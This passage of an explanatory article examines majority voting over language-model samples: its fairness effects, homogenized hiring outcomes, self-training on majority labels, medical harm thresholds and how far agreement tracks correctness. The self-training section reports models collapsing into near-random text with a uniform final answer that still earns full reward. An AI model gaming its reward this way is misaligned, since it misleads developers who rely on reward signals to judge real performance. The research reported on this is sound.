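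Voting can distort a group's total even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of voting Democratic, and the model's samples match that figure. A majority vote over many samples for each person would predict that the whole group votes Democratic, whereas averaging the samples would give the correct 60%. Qi and colleagues point out that averaging avoids the sudden jump at one half, though it can't correct biased probabilities.

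Changing the information in the profiles had more effect than repeating the question. Removing gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. But removing race increased the average error across groups by more than 40%, and telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. So the right change depends on the task, and perhaps on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which compares identical résumés under different names, reports that racial bias in hiring decisions reversed direction between model generations. An employer that upgrades its model therefore needs to audit the new one for bias.

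Combining several models can also help one group more than another. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained sets of ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order, then averaged their probabilities. When the networks judged whether a face belonged to someone aged 40 or over, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The gap between men and women in how often the system correctly gave the positive label also grew by 1.7 points. Across the 15 combinations of task and group, some gaps grew, some shrank and others barely changed.

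The researchers traced the effect to disagreement among the networks. Averaging can correct an error only if some networks avoid it, so a group on which the networks disagree more can benefit more. They confirmed this with pictures of clothes, giving one artificial group two different pictures per item and the other group the same picture twice. The networks disagreed more on the first group, and only that group benefited from averaging.

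Setting a separate decision threshold for each group brought the gaps back to the level of a single network and kept the gain in accuracy. This requires knowing each person's group and having correct answers for tuning the thresholds. The evidence comes from averaging the probabilities of image networks, so the size of the effect may be quite different when language models vote.

### Making arbitrary decisions consistent

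Voting does reduce the unfairness of treating similar people differently by chance. Suppose two equally qualified applicants each have a 90% chance of acceptance per sample. They receive different decisions 18% of the time with one sample each. A majority vote over five samples each reduces that to 1.7%, and nearly all the decisions are then correct.

The benefit is smaller in close cases. If two applicants each have a 50% chance of being accepted on a single output, they receive different decisions half the time, however many votes the employer takes. If each has a 40% chance, a majority vote over 51 outputs lowers the rate of different decisions from 48% to 14%, but mostly by rejecting both applicants.

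Training a model also involves chance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures how consistently models that differ only in their training examples classify the same person. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the models vary so much on some people that the decision is effectively arbitrary. The proposed remedy combines many models but abstains when their prediction would be arbitrary, which avoids presenting a nearly random result as settled.

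### The same person, rejected everywhere

Consistency within one company can be a problem when many companies use similar systems. Suppose the applicant with a 40% chance of passing per sample applies to five employers that all use the same model and prompt. If each employer draws one sample, all five reject the applicant 8% of the time. This rises to 15% if each employer takes a majority vote over five samples, and to 68% with 51 samples.

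Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term *outcome homogenization* for the same individuals or groups receiving bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every system rejects. Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model adapted to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method.

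Kim and colleagues studied the problem in hiring with 20 language models from five companies. The models rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 employers offered the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers ranking applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates who were rightly excluded.

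If all 20 employers use the same model, they interview the same 25% of applicants and exclude the rest. The same would happen if they all followed the combined ranking of one shared panel of models. Such a vote can make each employer's ranking less dependent on one model's quirks, but it can also remove the differences between employers that give applicants another chance.

Fewer interviews do not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so the choice of model affected who got jobs but not how many people did. When all the employers used the same model, they were least likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest, but the people they hired got jobs higher on their own preference lists. Sending out 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job in this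 market, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers ranked people at random.

Using the newest model from each company gave employers the best hires, ahead of a random mix of all 20 models. Accuracy can therefore matter more to employers than diversity, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that everyone adopting the same more accurate algorithm carries risks even if conditions never change unexpectedly.

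### When the majority answer becomes a training label

Voting normally leaves the model unchanged, so an employer can always return to single samples. That option disappears if developers train the model on the winning answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced that answer with a vote, in a method they call test-time reinforcement learning:

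1. Take the test questions without their answers and draw 64 samples for each.
2. Treat the most common answer as the correct label.
3. Reward samples that match the label with 1 and give the others 0.
4. Update the model and repeat, with new votes from the updated model.

The table shows the accuracy of single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
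| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

A single sample from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 samples from the original model, so training had done more than teach the model to repeat its earlier majority answers.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority label was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the majority label even when it was wrong, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

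A yes/no decision has no such protection, because a wrong label reverses every reward. For the applicant whom the model rejects in 60% of samples, a majority vote over 64 samples would produce the label "reject" about 95% of the time. Training would then reward rejection and penalise acceptance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given question, such rewards push the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. The applicant would eventually lose the 40% chance of acceptance that a single sample gave before training, and no one could tell from disagreement between samples that the case had been close.

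Real training covers many questions at once, and errors on different questions can cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates from majority labels and true labels in five small models on mathematics problems. On average, the two updates pointed in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

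Whether errors cancel depends on whether they share a pattern. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards preserved the direction of the training update, but reversing the same fraction by a single rule based on answer length destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions. A bias against one group of applicants would be such an error, though they did not test one. Even in mathematics, training on true labels eventually produced a better model than training on majority labels.

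Long training on a model's own majority answers can also make its accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers from 32 samples per problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model's peak accuracy matched the peak from training on true labels. On a third, harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of the level reached with true labels, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

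*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right result for an unrelated question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0. It received the full reward both times.

Shafayat and colleagues found that developers could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, when performance peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Fixed labels from the original model also stabilised training, as did using only the easiest third of the problems. Fixed labels stop an error from growing as the model changes, but they still contain the original model's bias.

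Later remedies try to detect unreliable votes or check for agreement with another source. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where accuracy under plain majority training fell sharply. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the winning answer's vote share on each question and how often the winning answer changes, to intervene before the correct answer disappears from the samples. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

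Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, although that count includes two in which all four methods collapsed. The method does not apply this caution when the majority is decisive, so it offers the least protection when a model is consistently biased.

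## Does voting remove the errors that do most harm?

Because a majority vote treats all wrong answers alike, it removes dangerous errors at about the same rate as harmless ones. On radiology questions, it removed few errors of either kind. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a system can require fewer votes for the cautious decision than for the risky one.

### Radiology questions with harm labels

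Wind and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions that describe imaging findings in words and have 865 answer options in total. Before any model ran, a radiologist marked 289 of the options (33%) as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could cause harm.

One question describes a newborn girl whose chest X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel. The correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Two of the three wrong options are high-risk because one would call for an urgent surgical assessment and the other for a different operation. The third is not high-risk because it names an overlapping condition that would not by itself change her treatment.

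The researchers tested 34 open-weight models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters and told them to reply with just a letter. In the closed-book condition, where the models saw only the question and its options, they averaged 73.5% accuracy and made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions.

Eight of the models were also tested with self-consistency voting at a temperature of 0.7. Six of them were sampled 20 times per question, DeepSeek-V3.2 five times and DeepSeek-R1 three times. The table shows averages over the eight models, in percent.

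| Information supplied | Accuracy, greedy answer | Accuracy, average sample | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, greedy answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Retrieved reference articles | 80.8 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Expert explanation plus a distracting sentence | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the closed-book condition, voting was 0.7 points more accurate than a greedy answer, a gain of between one and two questions out of 200. It prevented about one high-risk error for every two models. Only 0.2 points of the gain came from voting itself, because the average sample was already half a point more accurate than the greedy answer.

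The samples agreed too often for a vote to change much. After the vote, the models still made high-risk errors on 9.1% of questions. In about three quarters of these errors, at least 18 of the 20 samples gave the same answer.

The experiment may understate what self-consistency can do. Models without a reasoning mode could output at most ten tokens, so they could not write out any reasoning. Wang and colleagues designed the method for varied chains of reasoning, and Bahuguna's results suggest that it depends on them.

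### Three models voting together

Wind and colleagues also formed four ensembles of three models each and took a majority vote of the models' greedy answers. These are the closed-book results, in percent.

| Members | Accuracy: vote | Average member | Best member | High-risk errors: vote | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4-31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
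| Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 75.9 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 | 80.0 | 77.6 | 82.9 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 7.5 |

The four votes made high-risk errors on 7.4% of questions on average, compared with 12.0% for all 34 models. Most of that difference comes from the choice of member models, which averaged 8.5% on their own. Voting reduced both the members' overall errors and their high-risk errors by about 13%.

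The researchers repeated the test with retrieved articles and with the expert explanations. Across all 12 combinations, the vote was on average 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the best member, and its high-risk error rate was 0.8 points higher. As before, this comparison slightly favours the best member, which the researchers also picked separately for each measure. Still, in the second ensemble, adding two weaker voters to DeepSeek-R1 raised the high-risk error rate on closed-book questions from 5.5% to 7.5%.

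All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of closed-book questions, averaged over the four ensembles. These unanimous errors were about a third of the votes' errors. Each member would have made the same error alone, so voting did not introduce them, although Wind and colleagues describe them as a new failure mode of ensembles. Voting does make the wrong answer look as if a second and third opinion had confirmed it.

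The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error in the closed-book condition, and those 15 accounted for nearly half of all high-risk errors. On the worst one, every model was wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Adding more of these models to a vote would not have helped there.

### The effect of better evidence

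Giving the models better information reduced high-risk errors far more than voting did. For each question, the radiologist explained why the correct answer was correct, in a median of 32 words. When the 34 models read these explanations before answering, their average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and their high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Every model improved on both measures.

These figures are an upper bound, because the radiologist knew the answer. In one question on current guidelines for treating blocked leg arteries, the correct option is that patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent, and the explanation nearly repeats this. A live system has to find evidence without knowing which option it should support.

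Ordinary retrieval gives a more realistic comparison. With the simple lookup of reference articles mentioned earlier, the 34 models' high-risk error rate was 9.6%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from the explanations. Retrieval still did better than voting among the eight models in the self-consistency test, where one greedy answer with retrieved articles had a high-risk error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.1% for a closed-book vote.

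The absolute rates depend heavily on who assigns the labels. The first radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk, while a second, following the same written rules, marked 69%. The second figure is equivalent to about nine in ten of the wrong options, so nearly every error would count as high-risk under those labels. The two agreed on most of the clearest cases, since the second radiologist also marked 269 of the 289 options the first had marked.

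### Harm from leaving something out

Multiple-choice questions don't show a common kind of medical harm, failing to recommend something the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by whether taking or omitting them would cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

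Majority voting could make omissions more common. Suppose five samples each list recommended actions, and the system keeps an action only if at least three lists include it. The system would then drop an urgent referral that appears on only two lists. Including every action from every list would keep the referral, but also each sample's bad recommendations.

Wu and colleagues found that teams of models gave safer advice than single general-purpose models. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a similar benefit for councils, in which several models deliberate before they respond. Leading commercial models gave potentially harmful responses 33.2% of the time on their own, and councils of them did so about 14 percentage points less often. These results are consistent with the radiology study, because deliberating is a different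 procedure from counting separate answers, and because the councils were compared with the average model, which the radiology ensembles also outperformed.

Omissions made up 60.4% of the harm in council responses and 44.5% in single-model responses. This suggests that deliberation is better at removing bad advice than at adding what is missing. The larger share doesn't mean that councils left out more, because their responses caused less harm overall.

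### How many votes should it take to block a decision?

Suppose n voters check whether a prescription is dangerous, and each either objects or lets it pass. The system blocks the prescription if enough of them object. How many objections it should require depends on five quantities:

- b, the share of prescriptions that are dangerous
- d, the chance that a voter objects to a dangerous prescription
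- f, the chance that a voter objects to a safe one, which is lower than d
- M, the harm from missing a danger
- A, the harm from a false alarm

The rule for independent voters follows in four steps.

1. Before anyone votes, the odds that the prescription is dangerous are b/(1 − b).
2. Each objection multiplies the odds by d/f, and each vote to let it pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). The factors can simply be multiplied together because the votes are independent, given whether the prescription is dangerous.
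3. Blocking does less expected harm than passing when the odds of danger, multiplied by M, exceed A.
4. With s objections, the system should therefore block when

(d/f)ˢ · ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ˢ > (1 − b)A / (bM)

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the threshold:

s > [ln((1 − b)A/(bM)) + n · ln((1 − f)/(1 − d))] / ln(d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d)))

Li and Hai give the same rule in terms of votes to approve. A larger M lowers the number of objections needed, and a larger A raises it.

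Suppose 50 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and five voters each object to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Each objection multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and each vote to pass divides them by 4.5. The last two columns of the table give the total harm, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed dangerous prescription as either 10 or 100.

| Objections needed to block | Dangers missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Harm if a missed danger counts 10 | Harm if it counts 100 |
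|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single-vote veto) | 0.02 | 389 | 389 | 391 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 77 | 81 | 111 |
| 3 (majority) | 2.9 | 8 | 37 | 298 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 0.4 | 132 | 1,314 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 33.6 | 0.01 | 336 | 3,362 |
| One voter alone | 10 | 95 | 195 | 1,095 |

Blocking a prescription whenever any voter objects misses almost no dangerous prescriptions but blocks 41% of the safe ones. Blocking only when all voters object nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two thirds of the dangerous prescriptions, which is far worse than relying on one voter. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to block when at least two voters object.

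A majority vote can be the best rule even when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Here it remains the best rule until a missed danger is about 27 times as bad, because only one prescription in 20 is dangerous. Even when two of the five votes are objections, the odds are still about 27 to 1 that the prescription is safe. The single-vote veto becomes the best rule only when a missed danger is about 970 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the prescriptions were dangerous, blocking on two objections would be better than a majority vote as soon as a missed danger was 1.4 times as bad.

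### How correlation weakens each rule

In the table, the voters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that on 40% of the prescriptions, safe and dangerous alike, all five voters give the same verdict, as if one had voted five times, and that they vote independently on the rest. This gives a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models.

| Objections needed to block | Dangers missed, independent | Dangers missed, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
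|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single-vote veto) | 0.02 | 4.0 | 389 | 271 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 77 | 84 |
| 3 (majority) | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8 | 43 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 33.6 | 24.2 | 0.01 | 38 |

Each rule loses most of the protection it was chosen for. The veto now misses four dangers instead of almost none, and unanimity raises 38 false alarms instead of almost none. The majority vote misses more dangers and raises more false alarms. No threshold can bring missed dangers below four or false alarms below 38, because those errors come from prescriptions on which all five voters always give the same answer. If a missed danger counts as 100 units of harm, blocking on two objections is still the best rule, but its total harm rises from 111 to 505.

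Li and Hai also proved, in their model of hidden scores, that a veto misses more dangers and unanimity raises more false alarms as the voters become more correlated. For majority voting, they proved that a small correlation increases the harm, and they found no exception at higher correlations in 2,700 simulated settings.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) makes a similar calculation for three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. Their majority is wrong 11.4% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 6.1% of the time if their errors are independent. The review prints 5.7% instead of the 6.1% its own formula gives, which leaves out the cases where all three judges are wrong.

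Choosing the threshold according to the harm each error does still helps with real models. Li and Hai estimated the best thresholds on half of their test cases and measured the resulting losses on the other half. After allowing for how common bad cases were, accepting a bad case counted between a quarter and four times as much as rejecting a good one. Thresholds that used these weights but assumed independent voters reduced the average loss by 12.9% compared with a majority vote. Also modelling the correlations between voters changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases and brought the total reduction to 15.7%, so a team that can't measure correlations can get most of the benefit from the simpler formula. For committees of repeated samples from one model, the total reduction was only 2%, because the samples nearly always agreed and every threshold gave much the same result.

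Another option is to change which judges vote. Hossain and colleagues looked at 319 pairs of replies where a majority of judges had picked the worse one. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors produced a correct majority on 104 of those pairs, and on 97 of 523 in a second dataset. These counts cover only pairs that the majority originally got wrong, so they don't show how many correct majorities the same change would overturn.

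### A veto for the minority

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a lower threshold for objections with 14 models as judges. They judged whether feedback written by language models on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. About 7.5% of that feedback was invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that did not exist.

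Most of the judges accepted feedback too readily. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote preserved this bias and rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections out of 14 were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

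If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, the majority vote would catch 14 of them and the four-vote veto would catch 23. The veto would also reject 42 valid items and let 52 invalid ones through, so it would be a poor safety check if invalid items were dangerous. Jain and colleagues chose four votes for a different purpose, to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in that estimate, so the panel would accept about 93.5% of the items, close to the true 92.5%.

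A single-vote veto would have caught more of the invalid items, since at least one judge objected to about 74% of them. But all 14 judges accepted only 58% of the valid items, so the veto could have rejected as many as 42% of those. If 14 judges each caught 20% of the invalid items independently, at least one would object to 96% of them. In the experiment, about 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught them.

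Finding the best threshold required human labels. The veto also worked better when votes were missing, as 9.7% were, because some of the judges' replies were incomplete or did not match the feedback they were meant to assess. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid", so a missing vote counted against an item. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of the gaps. The veto counted only explicit objections, so missing votes hardly affected it. This is a risk in a safety check, because a judge's failure to reply in effect counts as approval.

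## How much does agreement say about correctness?

Developers can convert a vote count into a probability that the winning answer is right only if they know how accurate each vote is on that question. Usually they know only the votes' average accuracy over many questions. If some of those questions mislead the model, using the average can make an answer with an 85% chance of being right appear to have a 99.8% chance.

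### From the margin to a probability

Suppose each vote on a yes/no question is independently correct with the same known probability p. The winning answer gets h votes and the other gets k, so the margin is d = h − k.

1. If the winner is right, h votes are correct and k are wrong. The chance of this is C(h + k, h) · pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ.
2. If the winner is wrong, h votes are wrong and k are correct. The chance of this is C(h + k, h) · (1 − p)ʰpᵏ.
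3. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the winner is right. Everything cancels except (p/(1 − p))ᵈ.
4. As a probability, these odds are 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

At p = 0.7, an 8–6 split has a margin of two, so the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)²), or 84.5%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) compare this with the 93.8% overall accuracy of 14-vote majorities in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. A narrow split therefore justifies less confidence than the system's overall record, while a wide split such as 11–3, where the majority is right with probability 99.9%, justifies more.

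These percentages cover both possible verdicts together. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that the reliability of one particular verdict also depends on how common such cases are. The odds that a verdict is right equal its odds before the vote multiplied by (p/(1 − p))ᵈ. Suppose 5% of prescriptions are dangerous and each vote is right 70% of the time, whether the prescription is safe or dangerous. An 8–6 vote for "dangerous" is then right only 22% of the time, while an 8–6 vote for "safe" is right 99% of the time.

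The total number of votes does not appear in the formula. List points out that a 507–493 vote, with a margin of 14, should therefore inspire more confidence than a 12–0 vote. (This no longer holds if voters recognise one kind of case better than the other.)

Atkinson and Romeijn (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, object that nobody would still believe p = 0.7 after seeing a 507–493 vote. At that p, a thousand votes should split about 700–300, so 507–493 suggests that p is close to one half. They start by treating every p between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the votes. If the winner has h votes and the loser has k, the winner's chance of being right equals the chance of at most h heads in h + k + 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is 99.99% for 12–0 and 67% for 507–493. For 8–6 it is 70%, down from 84.5% when p is fixed at 0.7, while a 2–0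 vote with the same margin gets 87.5%.

This version still assumes that p is never below one half. Questions that break this assumption are the ones that produce confident wrong votes.

### Unanimity on a mixture of questions

Of the 1,000 prescriptions from earlier, 150 mislead the model. A single sample is right with probability 0.1 on those 150 and 0.9 on the other 850, which averages 0.78. The table compares how often the winner of a five-sample vote is right with what the margin formula gives for p = 0.78.

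| Vote | Expected cases per 1,000 | Winner actually right | Formula with p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 81.0 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 4–1 | 328.5 | 84.9% | 97.8% |
| 5–0 | 590.5 | 85.0% | 99.8% |

About 502 of the unanimous answers are right and 89 are wrong, so a unanimous answer is right 85% of the time. Nearly all the wrong ones come from the 150 misleading prescriptions. If q were 0.78 for every prescription, there would be about one unanimous error in 2,000 prescriptions. Unanimity is evidence that q is close to either 0 or 1, but it doesn't distinguish between the two. Taking more samples would not help, because a unanimous vote of 20 is also right 85% of the time.

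The correct calculation averages over questions before comparing the two possibilities, that the winning answer is right or that the losing answer is. Let q be the probability that a sampled answer to a given question is correct, and let h and k be the number of votes for the winner and the loser. Let A(h, k) be the average of qʰ(1 − q)ᵏ over all questions. The winner is right with probability A(h, k) / (A(h, k) + A(k, h)). This requires knowing how q varies across questions, which cannot be determined from a single accuracy figure.

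In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how often majority votes are wrong. They simulated votes of 50 samples on GPQA Diamond, giving every question GPT-4.1's average accuracy of 47% and spreading the errors evenly across the wrong answers. A wrong answer won 0.6% of the simulated votes, compared with 52% of the real ones. When they used each question's own accuracy instead, the simulated figure rose to 46%.

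### High agreement on hard questions

The real votes come from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). For a graduate computer science assignment, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The resulting 5,300 votes contain 265,000 samples and cover 394 different questions.

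Ding measured the rank correlation between the winning answer's vote share and whether that answer was correct. The correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and higher when correct winners tend to have larger shares. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 sets of results, which cover eight combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. These figures slightly understate the relationship because an answer can only be right or wrong. If no two vote shares were equal, even a perfect ranking could not score above 0.87.

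The table shows the results on GPQA, in percent. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the winning answer.

| Model | Winner right | Votes with high agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 62 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 58 | 59 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 77 | 48 |

On the same questions, GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but they were no more accurate. Almost half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding calls GPT-4.1 the frontier model, though current models are far stronger.

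On easier material, the same level of agreement is much better evidence of correctness. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave five identical answers to 75 of 77 questions from an official law school admission test. Those 75 included its only two errors, so its unanimous answers were right 97% of the time. The accuracy associated with a vote share on one task therefore cannot be assumed to hold on another.

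Ding's data are limited because participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. Ding later repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's did. The winning answer received an average of 89% of the votes for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini, but both models' winning answers were right 48% of the time.

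A check on Anthropic's models gave a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Opus's most common answer was right on only 58% of the questions, while in Althoubi's tests the far smaller Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, had at least half its samples right on 66% of the full GPQA set. Some of Opus's apparent errors may therefore be due to an unusually hard subset or mistakes in the answer key. Ding acknowledges that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

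### Agreement on a letter

Samples can also agree because a model prefers certain positions in a list of options. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct for 12 of them. He drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. Mini and GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there. The option with the most votes, whatever its letter, was the same in all three orders on 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1.

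Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's tendency to avoid D can't explain its drop, because D was correct just as often in the original order, so avoiding it should have lowered accuracy there too. Chance may explain part of the drop, as the sample is small. Mini might also have memorised some questions in their original order, or the scoring might have matched some shuffled letters to the wrong options. Shuffling the options between samples is a simple remedy for the position effect, because a bias toward one letter then splits the vote instead of producing false agreement.

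A near-unanimous vote can also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of votes on the same question in Ding's data for GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, the winning answer differed in 40% of all pairs and in 17% of those with a vote share of 98% or more.

### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang and colleagues also examined why samples agree when the winner is wrong. A question may have one tempting wrong answer that independent samples keep reaching. Alternatively, the samples in one vote may share something further, such as a participant's prompt. The researchers estimated how much of the agreement the first explanation accounts for:

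1. Take a vote that a wrong answer won.
2. From the other votes on the same question, estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate votes of independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the ones that a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the winner's average share in the simulated votes by its average share in the real ones.

A result of 100% means that a stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to produce all the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, the result was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

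The researchers then tested five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, using one prompt and four votes of 32 samples per question. This time the result was 100% to 106% in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. (Values above 100% come from estimating the preferences from only a few votes.) Samples drawn with a fixed prompt and fresh randomness should be independent, so a result near 100% is expected. It confirms that independent samples can all give the same wrong answer when the model is very likely to produce that answer.

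Differences between participants' prompts could explain the shortfall in Ding's data. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from one vote to the next, their simulation produced even more agreement than the real AIME votes. They could not confirm that prompt differences explain the shortfall, because the two datasets differ in both the models and how the samples were collected. The method also does not show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

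### Measuring the spread with semantic entropy

A system that returns only the winning answer discards the pattern of the other answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns that pattern into an uncertainty score for free-text answers. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, even though the prompt is the same each time.

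The method groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If s(c) is the share of samples in group c, the simplest version of *semantic entropy* is

H = −Σ s(c) · ln s(c), summed over the groups

Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. A 6–4 split has an entropy of 0.67, and a 6–1–1–1–1 split has 1.23. The winner has six votes in both splits, but it leads by two votes in the first and five in the second. The larger lead makes the second winner more likely to stay ahead if more samples are drawn, but the scattered answers suggest that the model is guessing, so neither the entropy nor the lead can replace the full count.

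Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of task and model, using open models such as LLaMA 2. They measured the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which is 50% for a random score. Semantic entropy reached 79%, compared with 69% for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

They also applied it to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This shows a reader which claims vary, even though a vote on the whole text would be impossible.

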